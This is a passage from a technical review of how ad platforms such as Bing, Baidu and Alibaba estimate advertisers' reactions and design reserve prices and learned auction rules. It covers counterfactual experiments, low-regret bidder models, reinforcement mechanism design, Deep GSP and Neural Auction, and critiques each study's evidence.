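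A platform can't raise bids directly, however, because it might charge advertisers more than they offered. Suppose an ad has a bid of $1.00 and a quality score of 0.10, and a rival's bid times its score is 0.11. A multiplier of 1.2 puts the ad first. If the platform applied the multiplier to the bid, making it $1.20, the price would be 0.11 ÷ 0.10 = $1.10, more than the advertiser bid. Bottou and colleagues apply it to the quality score instead, so the advertiser pays 0.11 ÷ 0.12 = $0.92. The page looks the same in both cases, so the platform can charge the lower price and still record what a bid of $1.20 would have produced.

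The random changes show what advertisers would gain from different bids, but the measurements do not include any advertiser's reaction. That reaction is predicted from the gains, using the equilibrium condition. Bottou and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet fully carried out this approach, and they do not compare a predicted change in bids with a real one.

The change in bids is also hard to estimate precisely, because calculating it requires second derivatives, such as the effect of the reserve on marginal cost, and these are much noisier than first derivatives. If the multipliers vary as widely as in Bing's reserve experiment, estimating a second derivative takes roughly 11 to 22 times as many pages as estimating a first derivative with the same margin of error. Smaller random changes disturb the auction less but increase this ratio.

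Some advertisers don't fit the model. If an ad hardly ever appears, the platform can't estimate its slopes. If an advertiser bids so high that it always gets the top position, a small change in its bid has no effect, so the platform can't use it to infer the advertiser's value. The formula also leaves out companies that would start bidding under the new rule, and it can't predict what advertisers do when no bid gives them a satisfactory return. It holds only for small changes, so a platform that wanted to move far from its current setting would have to take a small step, wait for bids to settle, and measure again.

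### Why small experiments miss the reaction

A standard experiment with a new auction rule doesn't show how advertisers change their bids in response. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019), by Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues at Google, explains why. A platform usually has to apply a new rule to everyone in an auction or to no one. Advertisers meet different rivals in different auctions, so it is practically impossible to give one group only the new rule and another only the old one. Platforms therefore apply the new rule to a random set of auctions, typically 1% or less. If it raises the cost per click by 10% in those auctions, each advertiser's average cost rises by about 0.1%, which is far less than the ordinary fluctuations in its reports.

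In theory, even such a small test can be enough. In *A/B Testing of Auctions*, Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov (2016) study a platform that runs auction A most of the time and auction B with probability ε. Bidders don't know which auction will use their bid, so in equilibrium they bid for the mixture of the two. Comparing the average revenue of A and B during the test is misleading because both averages come from bids chosen for that mixture.

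The two bidders from the earlier example have values uniform between $0 and $1. Auction A sells one item, and auction B sells two identical items, one for each bidder. In both auctions, winners pay their bids. If the platform ran only B, both bidders would bid $0 because they would win whatever they bid. In a test split equally between A and B, a bidder with value v bids v²/(2 + 2v) in equilibrium.

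| Auction | Average revenue during the test | Revenue if the platform ran only this auction |
|---|---|---|
| A: one item | $0.14 | $0.33 |
| B: two items | $0.19 | $0 |

For any fixed set of bids, selling two items brings in more than selling one, so the raw comparison would favour B.

Chawla and colleagues correct the comparison by sorting the bids and taking a weighted sum. The weights depend only on the auctions' rules and each bid's rank. To estimate A's revenue in this example, the platform multiplies each bid by 1 + q, where q is the share of bids below it, then averages the results for each bidder and adds the two averages. This gives $0.33, which is correct. For B, all the weights are zero, so the estimate is zero, which is also correct.

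The error of this estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of bids and depends little on how often the platform runs B. Cutting B's share of auctions from 1% to 0.01% at most doubles the error bound that Chawla and colleagues prove, whereas it would make the error ten times larger in an ideal experiment with separate bids for A and B. The bound holds even when B is so rare that the platform may never have run it during the test, because in equilibrium the possibility of B slightly affects every bid.

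Alaei and colleagues accept this result for fully rational bidders but doubt that real advertisers can notice and respond to such small changes. In *Mechanism Redesign*, Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov (2017) instead assume that advertisers observe any overall change in the mechanism and adapt their bids to it.

Swapping the two auctions shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption. Suppose the platform normally sells two items and tests the one-item auction 1% of the time. In equilibrium, nobody bids more than half a cent, and the estimate for the one-item auction is 100 times the average payment. If bidders ignore the test and bid nothing, the estimate is $0 instead of $0.33. The assumption matters less if bids in the current auction rise clearly with value, because those bids contain most of the information the platform needs, whether or not bidders notice the test.

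Chawla and colleagues tested their estimator only in simulations where bidders followed the equilibrium exactly, so the results can't settle the disagreement. Bing also could not have used the estimator directly, because it applies to auctions in which winners, or all bidders, pay their bids. In GSP, the equilibrium may not exist or may not be unique, and inferring one bidder's value requires the whole distribution of bids. Also, when a reserve price treats bidders alike, no method can tell their values apart.

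Yahoo had made its experiment noticeable by changing the reserve for entire keywords. Chawla and colleagues point out that such a test compares two policies by their average results across many markets. It can't determine the best setting for each market, such as how many mainline ads to show for a particular query.

### Bidders who are still learning

Both Bottou and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues assume that bidders have already found their best bids. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, replace this with a weaker assumption, that bidders have low regret. Regret is the difference between the average profit a bidder could have made with the best single fixed bid, chosen in hindsight, and the average profit it did make:

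regret = max over b′ of (1/T) Σₜ [profit in period t from bidding b′ − actual profit in period t].

The regret calculation leaves the rivals' bids as they were. A bidder with low regret may have changed its bid many times and made mistakes, as long as no constant bid would have done much better.

The platform doesn't know what a click is worth to an advertiser, so it can't calculate the advertiser's profit. But it can find the click values for which the advertiser's regret would be low. Suppose an advertiser got 50 clicks a day for $30. The platform replays the auctions and finds that a higher constant bid would have brought 70 clicks for $46, and a lower constant bid 40 clicks for $24. The higher bid would have been more profitable if a click were worth more than $16 ÷ 20 = $0.80, and the lower bid if a click were worth less than $6 ÷ 10 = $0.60. If these are the only alternatives, an advertiser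 with no regret must value a click at between $0.60 and $0.80. If its regret could be as high as $2 a day, the range widens to between $0.40 and $0.90.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to a week of Bing data from nine advertising accounts in one industry, all of which changed their bids frequently. For each listing (an ad and its keyword), they inferred the advertiser's value as the one that made regret smallest relative to profit. Regret was close to zero in almost 30% of listings. In the others, regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of the profit from the best fixed bid. An equilibrium condition like the one Bottou and colleagues use is therefore plausible for a minority of these listings. Bids averaged about 60% of the inferred values, but this figure can't be checked directly because the true values weren't observable.

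A value alone does not predict the next bid. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, add a rule for how the bidder learns:

next bid = current bid + η × (V × ∂Y/∂b − ∂Z/∂b).

The bidder raises its bid when extra clicks are worth more than they cost, and η determines how quickly. When the value of extra clicks equals their cost, the bid stops changing and the condition of Bottou and colleagues holds. In the example with one rival, raising the reserve from $0.20 to $0.30 moves the best bid from $0.50 to $0.55. With η = 0.002, the advertiser closes a fifth of the remaining gap in each period, and so about half of the original gap after three periods.

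Noti and Syrgkanis estimated V and η for several thousand Bing advertisers, using two weeks of bids on 13 popular keywords. The learning rule predicted bids about as well as standard machine-learning forecasts when market conditions were similar in the training and test data, and significantly better when conditions changed. It also did better than a model in which advertisers always choose the best reply to the latest competition. The rule recalculates the incentive when costs change, whereas the Markov model of He and colleagues has to learn from past reports how advertisers react to costs. Predictions improved further when the model allowed advertisers to value being seen even without a click. A platform that ignores this value may misjudge how advertisers would respond to losing a prominent position.

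Alaei and colleagues predict choices without assuming any particular learning rule. In their model, a bidder repeatedly chooses among k options, such as ad positions or bid levels. Each option has a fixed average value, which the platform doesn't know. Its cost changes from round to round, and both sides can see it. Regret is stricter here, because it compares each choice with the best option for that round's costs instead of with one fixed option. The platform assumes a limit on the bidder's total regret.

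The prediction algorithm tracks every combination of values consistent with that limit and the bidder's past choices. In each round, it predicts the option that would be best for the largest share of those combinations. If the bidder chooses something else, that choice rules out some combinations and improves later predictions.

Alaei and colleagues measure the algorithm by the regret it would have had if it had made the predicted choices itself. Counting correct predictions would be unfair, because nobody can predict a choice between two equally good options. They prove that the total regret of the predictions is at most proportional to (R + 1)n⁴ log T, where R is the limit on the bidder's own regret, n is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. If the best option is always better than the rest by a fixed margin, this bound also limits the number of wrong predictions.

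The fourth power makes the guarantee weak. Even without the constant factor, with ten possible bids and a bidder who never errs, the bound takes about 117,000 rounds, or 13 years of hourly bids, to fall below one unit of regret per round. One unit is the largest possible value of an option. Alaei and colleagues report no test on advertisers' data. The assumption of fixed values fits positions better than bids, since a new auction rule can change how many clicks a given bid brings.

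They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a total regret below k/4, even when the bidder itself has no regret. Their proof uses a series of rounds in which the bidder chooses between two options it previously couldn't afford, so its earlier choices don't show which one it prefers. The same problem arises when a new auction rule lets an advertiser afford a position it has never bought.

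## Baidu: changing reserve prices over time with a neural model of bidders

Researchers working with Baidu, China's largest search engine, trained a neural network to predict each advertiser's bids and used it to adjust reserve prices day by day to increase revenue. They described the method in *Reinforcement Mechanism Design, with Applications to Dynamic Pricing in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2017), and five of the ten authors worked at Baidu. The studies of Bing's low-regret bidders also predicted bids, and estimated what clicks were worth to advertisers, but did not go on to choose an auction rule. Earlier work by He and colleagues did use a fitted model of bidders to search for a rule, but it looked for one to keep permanently. The Baidu method produces a policy that picks new reserves according to how advertisers are bidding at the time. A revised version of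 the paper appeared at a conference as *Reinforcement Mechanism Design* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2020).

### From a fixed reserve to a policy

A policy that changes the reserve over time can earn more than any fixed reserve if bidders react with a delay. Suppose an advertiser pays $1.20 a day under a low reserve and $1.40 under a high one, but after two days in a row of the high reserve it cuts its bid and pays $0.80. A permanent high reserve soon brings in $0.80 a day, and a permanent low one brings in $1.20. Alternating between them brings in an average of $1.30 a day, because the advertiser never faces the high reserve two days in a row.

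Shen and colleagues treat the choice of reserves as a Markov decision process, in which an action earns an immediate reward and also affects the next state. The state s is the set of the bidders' current bid distributions. The action r is a set of personal reserve prices, one per bidder, and the reward is the expected revenue. The behaviour model supplies the next state. The platform looks for the sequence of reserves that maximises

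Σₜ γᵗ × REV(sₜ, rₜ),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future revenue counts.

Whether a price rise is worthwhile can depend on γ. In the earlier example of a bidder with two possible bids, the new rule earned 0.2 more from a high bid but raised the probability that the bidder would switch to the low bid, from 0.25 to 0.75. Solving that example as a decision process shows that the platform should charge the higher price if γ is below 0.8 and keep the old price if γ is above 0.8. Shen and colleagues do not report the γ they used.

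*Reinforcement mechanism design* (Tang, 2017) gave this approach its name and described a second application, at the shopping site Taobao. Taobao decides how often buyers see each seller, and sellers respond by changing their prices. The researchers specified the sellers' behaviour by hand. In their model, a seller either picks one of its recent prices at random or returns, with a little noise, to the price that recently earned it the most. For Baidu, the researchers learned the bidders' behaviour from data.

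### A neural network for each bidder

An advertiser may bid different amounts for different kinds of web user, so the network predicts a distribution of bids for the next day instead of a single bid. Shen and colleagues divided the range of bids into 100 intervals, each containing about the same number of past bids. They used a long short-term memory network with 128 hidden units, which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Its inputs cover four consecutive days and include the advertiser's bid distributions and performance reports, which give impressions in each position, clicks and total payment. The 2020 version also includes the month, the day of the month and the day of the week, because many campaigns are seasonal.

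The network takes logarithms of the figures in the reports because advertisers at Baidu seemed to react to relative changes. A hundred extra clicks matter much more to an advertiser with 200 a day than to one with two million.

Such a network can represent sudden reactions to cost, which the 2013 bell curve could not. Shen and colleagues describe their behaviour model as taking the mechanism's parameters as inputs, but their list of features contains no reserve price, so a new reserve changes the predicted bids only by changing the performance reports. With these inputs, the Baidu work keeps a main assumption that Tang had criticised in the earlier work, that the same behaviour model applies under every rule.

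Baidu's logs were better suited to this than logs collected under a single auction rule, because Baidu randomised its reserve prices, so the same bid could cost different amounts. But the reserve prices in the logs were fairly low, so the logs contained little evidence about high ones.

Each advertiser's network also has little data to learn from. The logs take up over 70 terabytes, with a record for every ad impression, but they cover only eight months. The network learns from one bid distribution per day, which gives it about 216 days of data after a tenth is set aside for testing. It has at least 130,000 adjustable weights, so it could easily fit chance patterns in the advertiser's history.

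On the test data the average cross-entropy was 1.67. If pₖ is the share of bids that fell in interval k and qₖ the predicted share, the cross-entropy is

−Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ,

and lower values are better. Predicting equal shares for all 100 intervals would give 4.61, so the network clearly learned where each advertiser tends to bid. How well it predicts changes is less clear. Even a perfect forecast scores 1.61 when the bids are spread evenly over five intervals, so most of the 1.67 may be unavoidable. A forecast that tomorrow's bids will be the same as today's might also do well. Shen and colleagues reply that advertisers in a live experiment changed their bids quite often, but they do not give the score of that simple forecast.

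### Planning five steps ahead

With three bidders and three possible changes to each bidder's reserve, the platform has 27 options at every step and about 14 million possible five-step sequences. Shen and colleagues allowed only 95%, 100% or 105% of the current reserve, partly to keep this number down and partly to protect advertisers from sudden changes in their results, which could destabilize the platform. They limited the method to keywords with few major bidders because the number of options grows exponentially with the number of bidders, and because reserves matter less where there is more competition.

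To choose among the sequences they used Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its simulations on the options that look best so far:

1. From the current state, try each option once. After that, choose the option with the highest value of Q + √2 × √(ln N ÷ n), where Q is its average result so far (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to this state. The second term favours options the search has rarely tried.
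2. Simulate the auction five million times to estimate revenue under the chosen reserves, and use the networks to predict the next bids.
3. Continue to a depth of five steps, then use the revenues found along the way to update Q for each option on the path.
4. After at most 5,000 such explorations, apply the best first step, and plan again when the next change is due.

Shen and colleagues considered training a second neural network to choose the reserves directly. They decided against it because the network would depend heavily on the behaviour model and because advertisers join and leave all the time. Tree search, by contrast, can start afresh from whichever bidders are present.

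Five steps may be too short a horizon. With daily changes, the search covers only five days, but in a live experiment at Baidu, revenue took 10 to 20 days to fall back after a large rise in reserves. A five-day plan would include most of the early gain and miss much of the later loss. Replanning each day does not solve this, since each new plan also covers only five days.

### The simulated test

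Shen and colleagues chose 400 keywords with high, stable search volume, where three or fewer bidders brought in at least 80% of the revenue. These keywords accounted for about 10% of Baidu's revenue, so a 10% gain on them would raise the total by about 1%. The researchers simulated 120 days under each of the following strategies, using the fitted networks to generate the bids.

| Strategy | How it sets reserves | Simulated revenue |
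|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Plans five steps ahead, with a change every day | Highest in the long run |
| Greedy | Moves one randomly chosen bidder's reserve by 5% each day | Slightly below tree search |
| Policy gradient (2020 version only) | Moves every bidder's reserve by 5% each day | Slightly below greedy, but smoother and quicker to settle |
| Static optimum | Keeps the reserves that would earn the most on the initial bids | Jumps on the first day, then falls steeply and settles after two weeks, above Baidu's reserves |
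| Baidu | Uses Baidu's existing reserves, without the randomisation | Settles within a few days |
| Flat | 50 cents for every bidder | Below the static optimum |

Shen and colleagues plot revenue relative to the level at which Baidu's own reserves settled. They call the improvement dramatic but don't give a number for it.

The static optimum is the reserve b that maximises b × (1 − F(b)), where F is the distribution of the advertiser's own bids. Yahoo's reserves maximised the same expression using the distribution of values instead. The difference is large for an advertiser that bids below its value. In the GSP example, advertiser A always bid $1.40 for a click worth $2.00 to it. The static optimum for A is $1.40, so the platform collects A's whole bid until A reacts, which explains the jump on the first day.

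Greedy's strong result is surprising, because it takes into account bidders' reactions to past reserves but doesn't predict their reaction to the next one. Each day it checks whether tomorrow's revenue would exceed today's if it lowered one reserve by 5%. If so, it lowers that reserve, and otherwise it raises it by 5%. In the model, tomorrow's bids depend only on reports up to today, so they are the same whichever reserve greedy picks. Shen and colleagues suggest that the advertisers may not be very strategic. The short horizon and small steps may also have limited how much tree search could improve on greedy.

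In a second simulation, tree search changed the reserves less often. Both versions of the paper state that longer gaps between changes bring in more revenue, but in their detailed results, weekly changes earned several percent less than daily ones, and a change every three days earned about as much as greedy. The 5% limit may explain part of the difference, because a reserve that rises by 5% a week takes 15 weeks to double, which is nearly the whole simulation.

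The simulated market probably exaggerates the effect of reserves. Baidu sold three ad positions on most keywords, and the researchers modelled only three bidders on each. Every modelled bidder that meets its reserve therefore gets a position, and the lowest one pays exactly its reserve. On the real site, a fourth advertiser's bid could already have pushed that price up, so raising the reserve would have added less.

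### Scoring a policy on the model that chose it

The same networks guided the tree search and supplied the bids used to score it, so the test cannot distinguish a good policy from one that exploits errors in the networks. Suppose the 27 options all earn the same in reality, but the model's estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2%. The option with the highest estimate will look about 4% better than average, and scoring it with the same model will show the same 4% gain. Simulating five million auctions does not correct this error, because it removes only the random variation within the model.

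The same problem affects the other strategies less. A flat reserve of 50 cents is chosen without the model, so errors in the networks are as likely to lower its score as to raise it. Tree search selects whatever the networks rate highest, so errors in its favour accumulate. This bias alone could put tree search ahead of the fixed reserves, and its small lead over the greedy strategy is particularly doubtful.

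Repeated planning makes this worse because it takes the market into situations the log doesn't cover. If a network wrongly predicts that an advertiser will tolerate a reserve far above any it has faced, the search will keep moving toward such reserves, and nothing in the simulation will correct the error. Real advertisers' responses would correct it within weeks, but the platform would lose money in the meantime.

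He and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring their rule on simulated bidders that did not follow the fitted model. Shen and colleagues could have done something similar, for example by training a second set of networks on different months and scoring the policy on those. Errors common to both sets would remain, including any caused by the lack of high reserves in the log, but the score would no longer include apparent gains that come from chance patterns in one training sample.

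### What Baidu tried on real advertisers

The 2020 version reports one live experiment that the 2017 version leaves out. Baidu had earlier set the reserve price for each pair of keyword and bidder to the static optimum. Revenue was high at first, dropped after about 10 to 20 days, and settled about 10% above its original level. Shen and colleagues report that their simulation of the static optimum closely matches this pattern.

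This is the best evidence for the behaviour model because it concerns a large change in reserves and the reactions of real advertisers. It would be stronger if the paper stated whether the experiment took place during the eight months of training data. If it did, the networks may have learned the pattern directly. The paper also does not report the number of keywords, a margin of error or a control group, all of which Ostrovsky and Schwarz reported for Yahoo.

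The 10% gain came from fixed reserves that Baidu had calculated as if bids would never change, so it does not show that planning works. Advertisers' reactions removed only part of the initial gain, so on these keywords the new reserves still improved on Baidu's old ones. The further gain from tree search was measured only in the simulation.

Shen and colleagues also state that Baidu has put a "mild version" of their framework into use and that it significantly increases revenue, citing Baidu's results for the first quarter of 2018. Baidu (2018) reported using reinforcement learning for the first time in Phoenix Nest, its advertising system, but did not mention reserve prices or any effect on revenue. Its online marketing revenue grew 23% in a year, but the results don't show how much of that growth came from the new system.

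Baidu's managers described a different use of the technology. In the first-quarter 2018 earnings call, transcribed in Statement Dog's *百度 (BIDU) 2018 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, chief operating officer Qi Lu said the new system would match ads to users better and increase clicks and conversions. When an analyst asked him to quantify the revenue gain from this and other improvements, he gave no figure. In the next quarter's call, transcribed in Statement Dog's *百度 (BIDU) 2018 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, chief executive Robin Li described Moonrise, a deep reinforcement learning system that suggests keywords, photos and videos to advertisers. Baidu may have used dynamic reserves without mentioning them to investors, and five of its employees co-wrote the paper. But the document cited as proof does not confirm this, and Shen and colleagues publish no live comparison of their policy with the old reserves.

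Shen and colleagues acknowledge that personal reserves based on an advertiser's own bids can also seem unfair. They point out that the same framework could be used to set one reserve for everyone or to optimize for welfare instead of revenue.

*Dynamic Reserve Price Design for Lazada Sponsored Search* (Li, 2022) sets a reserve for each search on the shopping platform Lazada, using neither personal reserves nor a model of bidders. The reserve is higher when the web user is less likely to click or buy. Poor ads put people off using Lazada's search, and the reserve makes advertisers cover this hidden cost. An advertiser's own bid does not affect its reserve, so in a second-price auction for one position it has no reason to bid below its value. Lazada fully deployed the method after live A/B tests. Unlike Baidu's method, it chooses which searches to sell and does not try to extract more from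 bidders who pay less than their value.

### Later work on planning and simulators

More recent research supports planning with a model when the model is accurate. *DynamAuction* (Patard, Pla and colleagues, 2026) simulates one advertiser bidding in a long series of auctions, where each win changes the value of the next. For example, showing the same person the same banner again is usually worth less. Like Baidu's planners, those in *DynamAuction* use a model to compare sequences of actions, carry out only the first action, and then plan again. In the main test, they earned more than a tuned bid-shading rule and three standard deep reinforcement learning methods.

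In that study the advertiser does the planning, and the researchers wrote the environment, so the results provide little evidence about models fitted to real bidders. But the environment illustrates a difference between advertisers that Baidu's networks might miss. If an advertiser's value depends on which web users have already seen its ad, two advertisers with the same four days of bids and reports may react differently to a higher reserve.

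Learned prices can also beat fixed ones where buyers' behaviour is simpler. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a mechanism that offers items at posted prices to one buyer at a time. In simulations with up to 20 buyers and five items, the learned prices achieved nearly the maximum welfare and clearly beat static prices. The advantage was greatest when buyers' values were correlated, because each purchase then gives information about later buyers' values.

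*Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) simulates other rules for search auctions by estimating each advertiser's value for a sale and deriving the bids that this value implies under the new rule. It doesn't use a network to predict bids. It assumes that advertisers' values stay the same across rules, whereas Shen and colleagues assume that advertisers' reactions to their reports stay the same. Like Yahoo's equilibrium model, this method needs a correct theory of how advertisers turn values into bids.

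Researchers still disagree on how far to trust such simulations. *Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables* (2025) notes that relatively little is known about how to use real data to evaluate new auction rules. Advertisers' budgets are one difficulty, because a change that makes one campaign run out of money earlier also alters the competition for the others. Baidu's simulation has no explicit budgets, although its networks may pick up some of their effects. *Beyond IPS* (2026) considers auction simulators powerful when the platform's systems are stable and fully specified, but that condition doesn't cover how bidders behave, which Baidu had to learn.

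*Breaking Determinism* (2025) compares offline estimates for ad auctions with the results of online experiments and finds that they agree closely. Its method estimates an ad's chance of winning from a model of competing prices, because auction logs don't record the chance that a losing ad would have appeared. Baidu could have tested its planner in a similar way, by running the policy on some keywords for several months and comparing the revenue with the simulation.

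## Alibaba: learned auctions with several goals and automated bidders

Alibaba, which owns the Chinese shopping site Taobao, wants its ad auctions to raise revenue and show people ads they will click and products they will buy. Its researchers trained neural networks to rank ads by a weighted combination of such goals and used the networks in live auctions. Unlike the Baidu planner, these networks do not predict how bids will change. Taobao's advertisers can also leave bidding to an algorithm, which the company that sets the auction rule often runs.

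### How the weights change the rule

The earlier example of two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1 has an exact answer for any mix of revenue and welfare. With a reserve r,

revenue = 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³

welfare = (2/3)(1 − r³).

The welfare formula counts the higher of the two values whenever it is at least r. If the platform gives welfare a weight of λ and revenue a weight of 1 − λ, the derivative of the weighted sum is

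2r × [(1 − λ) − (2 − λ)r],

so the best reserve is (1 − λ)/(2 − λ). At this price, the same weighted average of a bidder's value and its virtual value is zero.

| Weight on welfare | Best reserve | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

A reserve of 1/3 adds 74% as much revenue as a reserve of 0.5 and loses 30% as much welfare. A low reserve loses little welfare because it blocks a sale only when both bidders' values are low. The tradeoff worsens as the reserve rises. At 0.4, a small increase in the reserve loses two cents of welfare for each cent of revenue it adds.

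### Deep GSP

Taobao has more than two goals, and no formula connects them to a ranking rule. *Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) combines five metrics, each measured per ad view: revenue, clicks, additions to the shopping cart, orders, and the value of goods sold. The platform chooses the weights and can change them, for example to favour orders during a shopping festival. None of the five measures welfare as economists define it. The value of goods sold comes closest, but it includes what the goods cost the seller.

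In Deep GSP, an ad's rank score is its bid times a multiplier, which replaces the quality score. A neural network computes the multiplier from the bid, the predicted click and order probabilities, the product's price, the web user's profile and other features. The price per click is the next ad's rank score divided by the ad's own multiplier, as in ordinary GSP.

A second network learns from the log to predict the weighted sum of goals that a set of scores will produce, and the scoring network adjusts its scores to raise that prediction. Each training step covers a single auction and ignores later bids, so the scoring network can't anticipate how bids will change. In the live system, Alibaba retrained it every 15 minutes, which let it adapt after bids had changed.

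Zhang and colleagues try to remove advertisers' reasons to react, rather than modelling their reactions. With one ad position, an auction is truthful if raising a bid never loses the position and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Training therefore penalises any score that falls when the bid rises. But the price is only approximately right, because the pricing formula treats the multiplier as a constant, although the multiplier depends on the bid.

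An example in the paper shows why this matters. Three ads with bids of 10, 2.40 and 1.30 per click and click probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 compete for two positions. GSP shows the first two. A rank score of (bid/10)^0.4 × (click probability)^0.7 puts the first ad on top and the third below it, which raises revenue per page from 0.87 to 1.33 and expected clicks from 0.3 to 0.4. But the top advertiser now pays 9.54 per click. The calculated revenue gain assumes that it keeps bidding 10, although with a bid of 9 it would keep its position and pay 8.96.

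On Taobao the learned multipliers depended much less on the bid. Prices averaged within about 1% of the exact ones, although overcharges and undercharges could cancel out. Zhang and colleagues also tested the auction by making small changes to bids in simulated auctions with one position. Deep GSP scored between 0.982 and 0.994, on a scale where a truthful auction scores 1 and a first-price auction scores 0. For several positions, they prove only that an equilibrium exists, not that advertisers would bid the same in it as they did under the old rule.

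A change of goals can also hurt advertisers who had done well under the old ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that

advertiser's gain under the new rule ≥ (1 − ε) × its average gain under the old rule,

where the gain is value minus payment. Training subtracts a large penalty whenever a rule breaks this limit. They simulated a switch from maximising revenue to maximising clicks:

| Permitted loss ε | Advertisers' gain, relative to the old rule | Platform's objective, relative to no limit |
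|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 78.6% |
| 0.3 | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| No limit | 64.0% | 100% |

Full protection reduced the platform's objective by more than a quarter. The limit is enforced through a penalty, so it can be broken. At ε = 0.3, advertisers ended slightly below the intended minimum of 70%.

Alibaba tested Deep GSP live on 1% of Taobao's traffic on August 1, 2020, comparing it with GSP that used an adjustable exponent on click probability. All figures are changes per ad view.

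| Goals in the objective | Revenue | Clicks | Orders | Value of goods sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +5.2% | +3.1% | +0.8% | −2.0% |
| Revenue and clicks | −0.3% | +12.8% | +20.0% | +7.5% |
| Revenue and orders | 0.0% | +1.4% | +7.5% | +31.0% |
| Revenue and value of goods sold | +0.2% | +3.3% | +3.6% | +38.7% |
| All five | +1.8% | +6.2% | +5.9% | +3.7% |

The training objective changed the results a lot, but the finer comparisons are doubtful. Orders rose more when the network trained on clicks than when it trained on orders, and the paper gives no margins of error. A one-day test on 1% of traffic also can't show how advertisers would respond, for the reasons Alaei and colleagues gave.

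### Neural Auction

The Microsoft researchers had asked for a smoother objective, since revenue jumps when two ads trade places. Deep GSP gets around those jumps with its second network. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Auction*, instead replace the ranking with probabilities during training. For two ads with scores s₁ and s₂, the first ad gets the top position with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)/t)).

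With scores of 1.0 and 0.9, this is 73% if t is 0.1 and nearly 100% if t is 0.01. Expected revenue changes smoothly with the scores, so training can adjust the network directly. In live auctions, the system uses ordinary sorting.

The network computes an ad's score from straight lines that all rise with the bid. It takes the highest of 20 lines in each of five groups, then the lowest of the five results. A higher bid therefore always gives a higher score, and the platform can calculate the exact price by solving for the bid on each line. For example, if an ad's score is the smaller of 2b and b + 1 and the next ad scores 3, the price is 2. The same ad may win against weak rivals and lose against strong ones, so another part of the network summarises the competing ads, leaving out their bids.

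Liu and colleagues trained the network on five million records from GSP auctions. They recalculated the prices under each new rule but kept the logged bids, as ERM does. They justify this by modelling the advertiser as a value maximiser, which wants the highest position whose price does not exceed its limit and cares about paying less only if the position stays the same. In the first GSP example, advertiser A bid $1.40 for clicks worth $2.00 because the lower position was more profitable. A value maximiser with a limit of $2.00 would bid $2.00 and take the top position at $1.50. GSP is truthful for such bidders, as is any auction with rising scores and exact prices, so the logged bids would remain valid under the new rule.

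To check this, Liu and colleagues tried 100 random bids for each bidder in 1,000 auctions. No bidder could get a better position at an acceptable price. The best change of bid saved an average of 0.028% to 0.118% of the payment, depending on the goals, compared with 13% to 22% in a first-price version. Bidders can still save a little because a few of an ad's features depend indirectly on its bid.

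However, Taobao's bidding service recalculates an advertiser's limit for each page from the state of the campaign, including its budget and average cost. If a new auction rule makes clicks more expensive in the morning, the service may lower its bids in the afternoon. The check changes one bid in one auction, so it can't detect this reaction.

Alibaba tested the auction on 1% of traffic for two weeks in early 2021, about a billion auctions. The comparison was with a GSP auction whose rank score adds predicted clicks and orders to the bid by a fixed formula. The researchers adjusted the weights until revenue matched, then compared the other figures:

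| Goal, at equal revenue | Deep GSP | Neural Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | +6.4% | +11.6% |
| Orders | +6.4% | +31.3% |
| Value of goods sold | +2.8% | +16.2% |

In a separate, nearly two-month test against ordinary GSP, revenue rose by 5.7%, clicks by 18.9%, orders by 14.7% and the value of goods sold by 14.5%. This is better evidence than the one-day test because bidding services had time to react. But the paper does not report how bids changed or whether campaigns used the same budget in both auctions. If they did, their bids reflected both rules, and the result may not hold when all traffic moves to the new auction.

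### Sellers who learn what to charge

*Reinforcement Mechanism Design for e-commerce* (Cai, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2017) does model sellers' reactions. As in Tang's Taobao example, a shopping site divides buyers' views among sellers who set their own prices. A buyer who sees a price p, between 0 and 1, buys with probability 1 − p.

The site wants to maximize total sales revenue, which is p(1 − p) per view at price p and peaks at a price of 0.50. A seller with a cost of 0.40 earns (1 − p)(p − 0.40) per view, so it prefers a price of 0.70, where it earns 0.09. At 0.50 it earns only 0.05. If the site gives the seller twice as many views at the lower price, the seller earns 0.10 instead of 0.09 and has a reason to switch.

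The sellers don't know the site's rule, so they learn from their own profits. Cai and colleagues gave them four standard learning methods, which differ in how they balance trying new prices against repeating profitable ones. The site's neural network uses each seller's latest views, price, transactions and revenue to divide the next round's views, with the goal of maximising revenue over time.

In simulations with 200 sellers, the network earned more than a rule that gave sellers views in proportion to their last revenue, a rule that learned which sellers did best, and a standard deep reinforcement learning method. This held for each of the four methods that sellers used to learn, and for a mixture of them. Cai and colleagues show these results as curves, without percentages. The network trained and competed on the same kinds of simulated seller, so its lead could shrink if real sellers learn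 differently. *Speeding up the Metabolism in E-commerce by Reinforcement Mechanism Design* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar method to products at different stages of their commercial life, also in simulation.

### When an algorithm places the bids

Cai and colleagues had to guess how sellers learn. A platform that places the bids itself knows the procedure. In automated bidding, the advertiser states a goal and some limits, such as "as many sales as possible for at most $500 a day and $20 per sale", and an algorithm chooses the bid in each auction. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey from Google, write the usual task as

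maximise total value, subject to

total payment ≤ budget

total value ≥ target × total payment.

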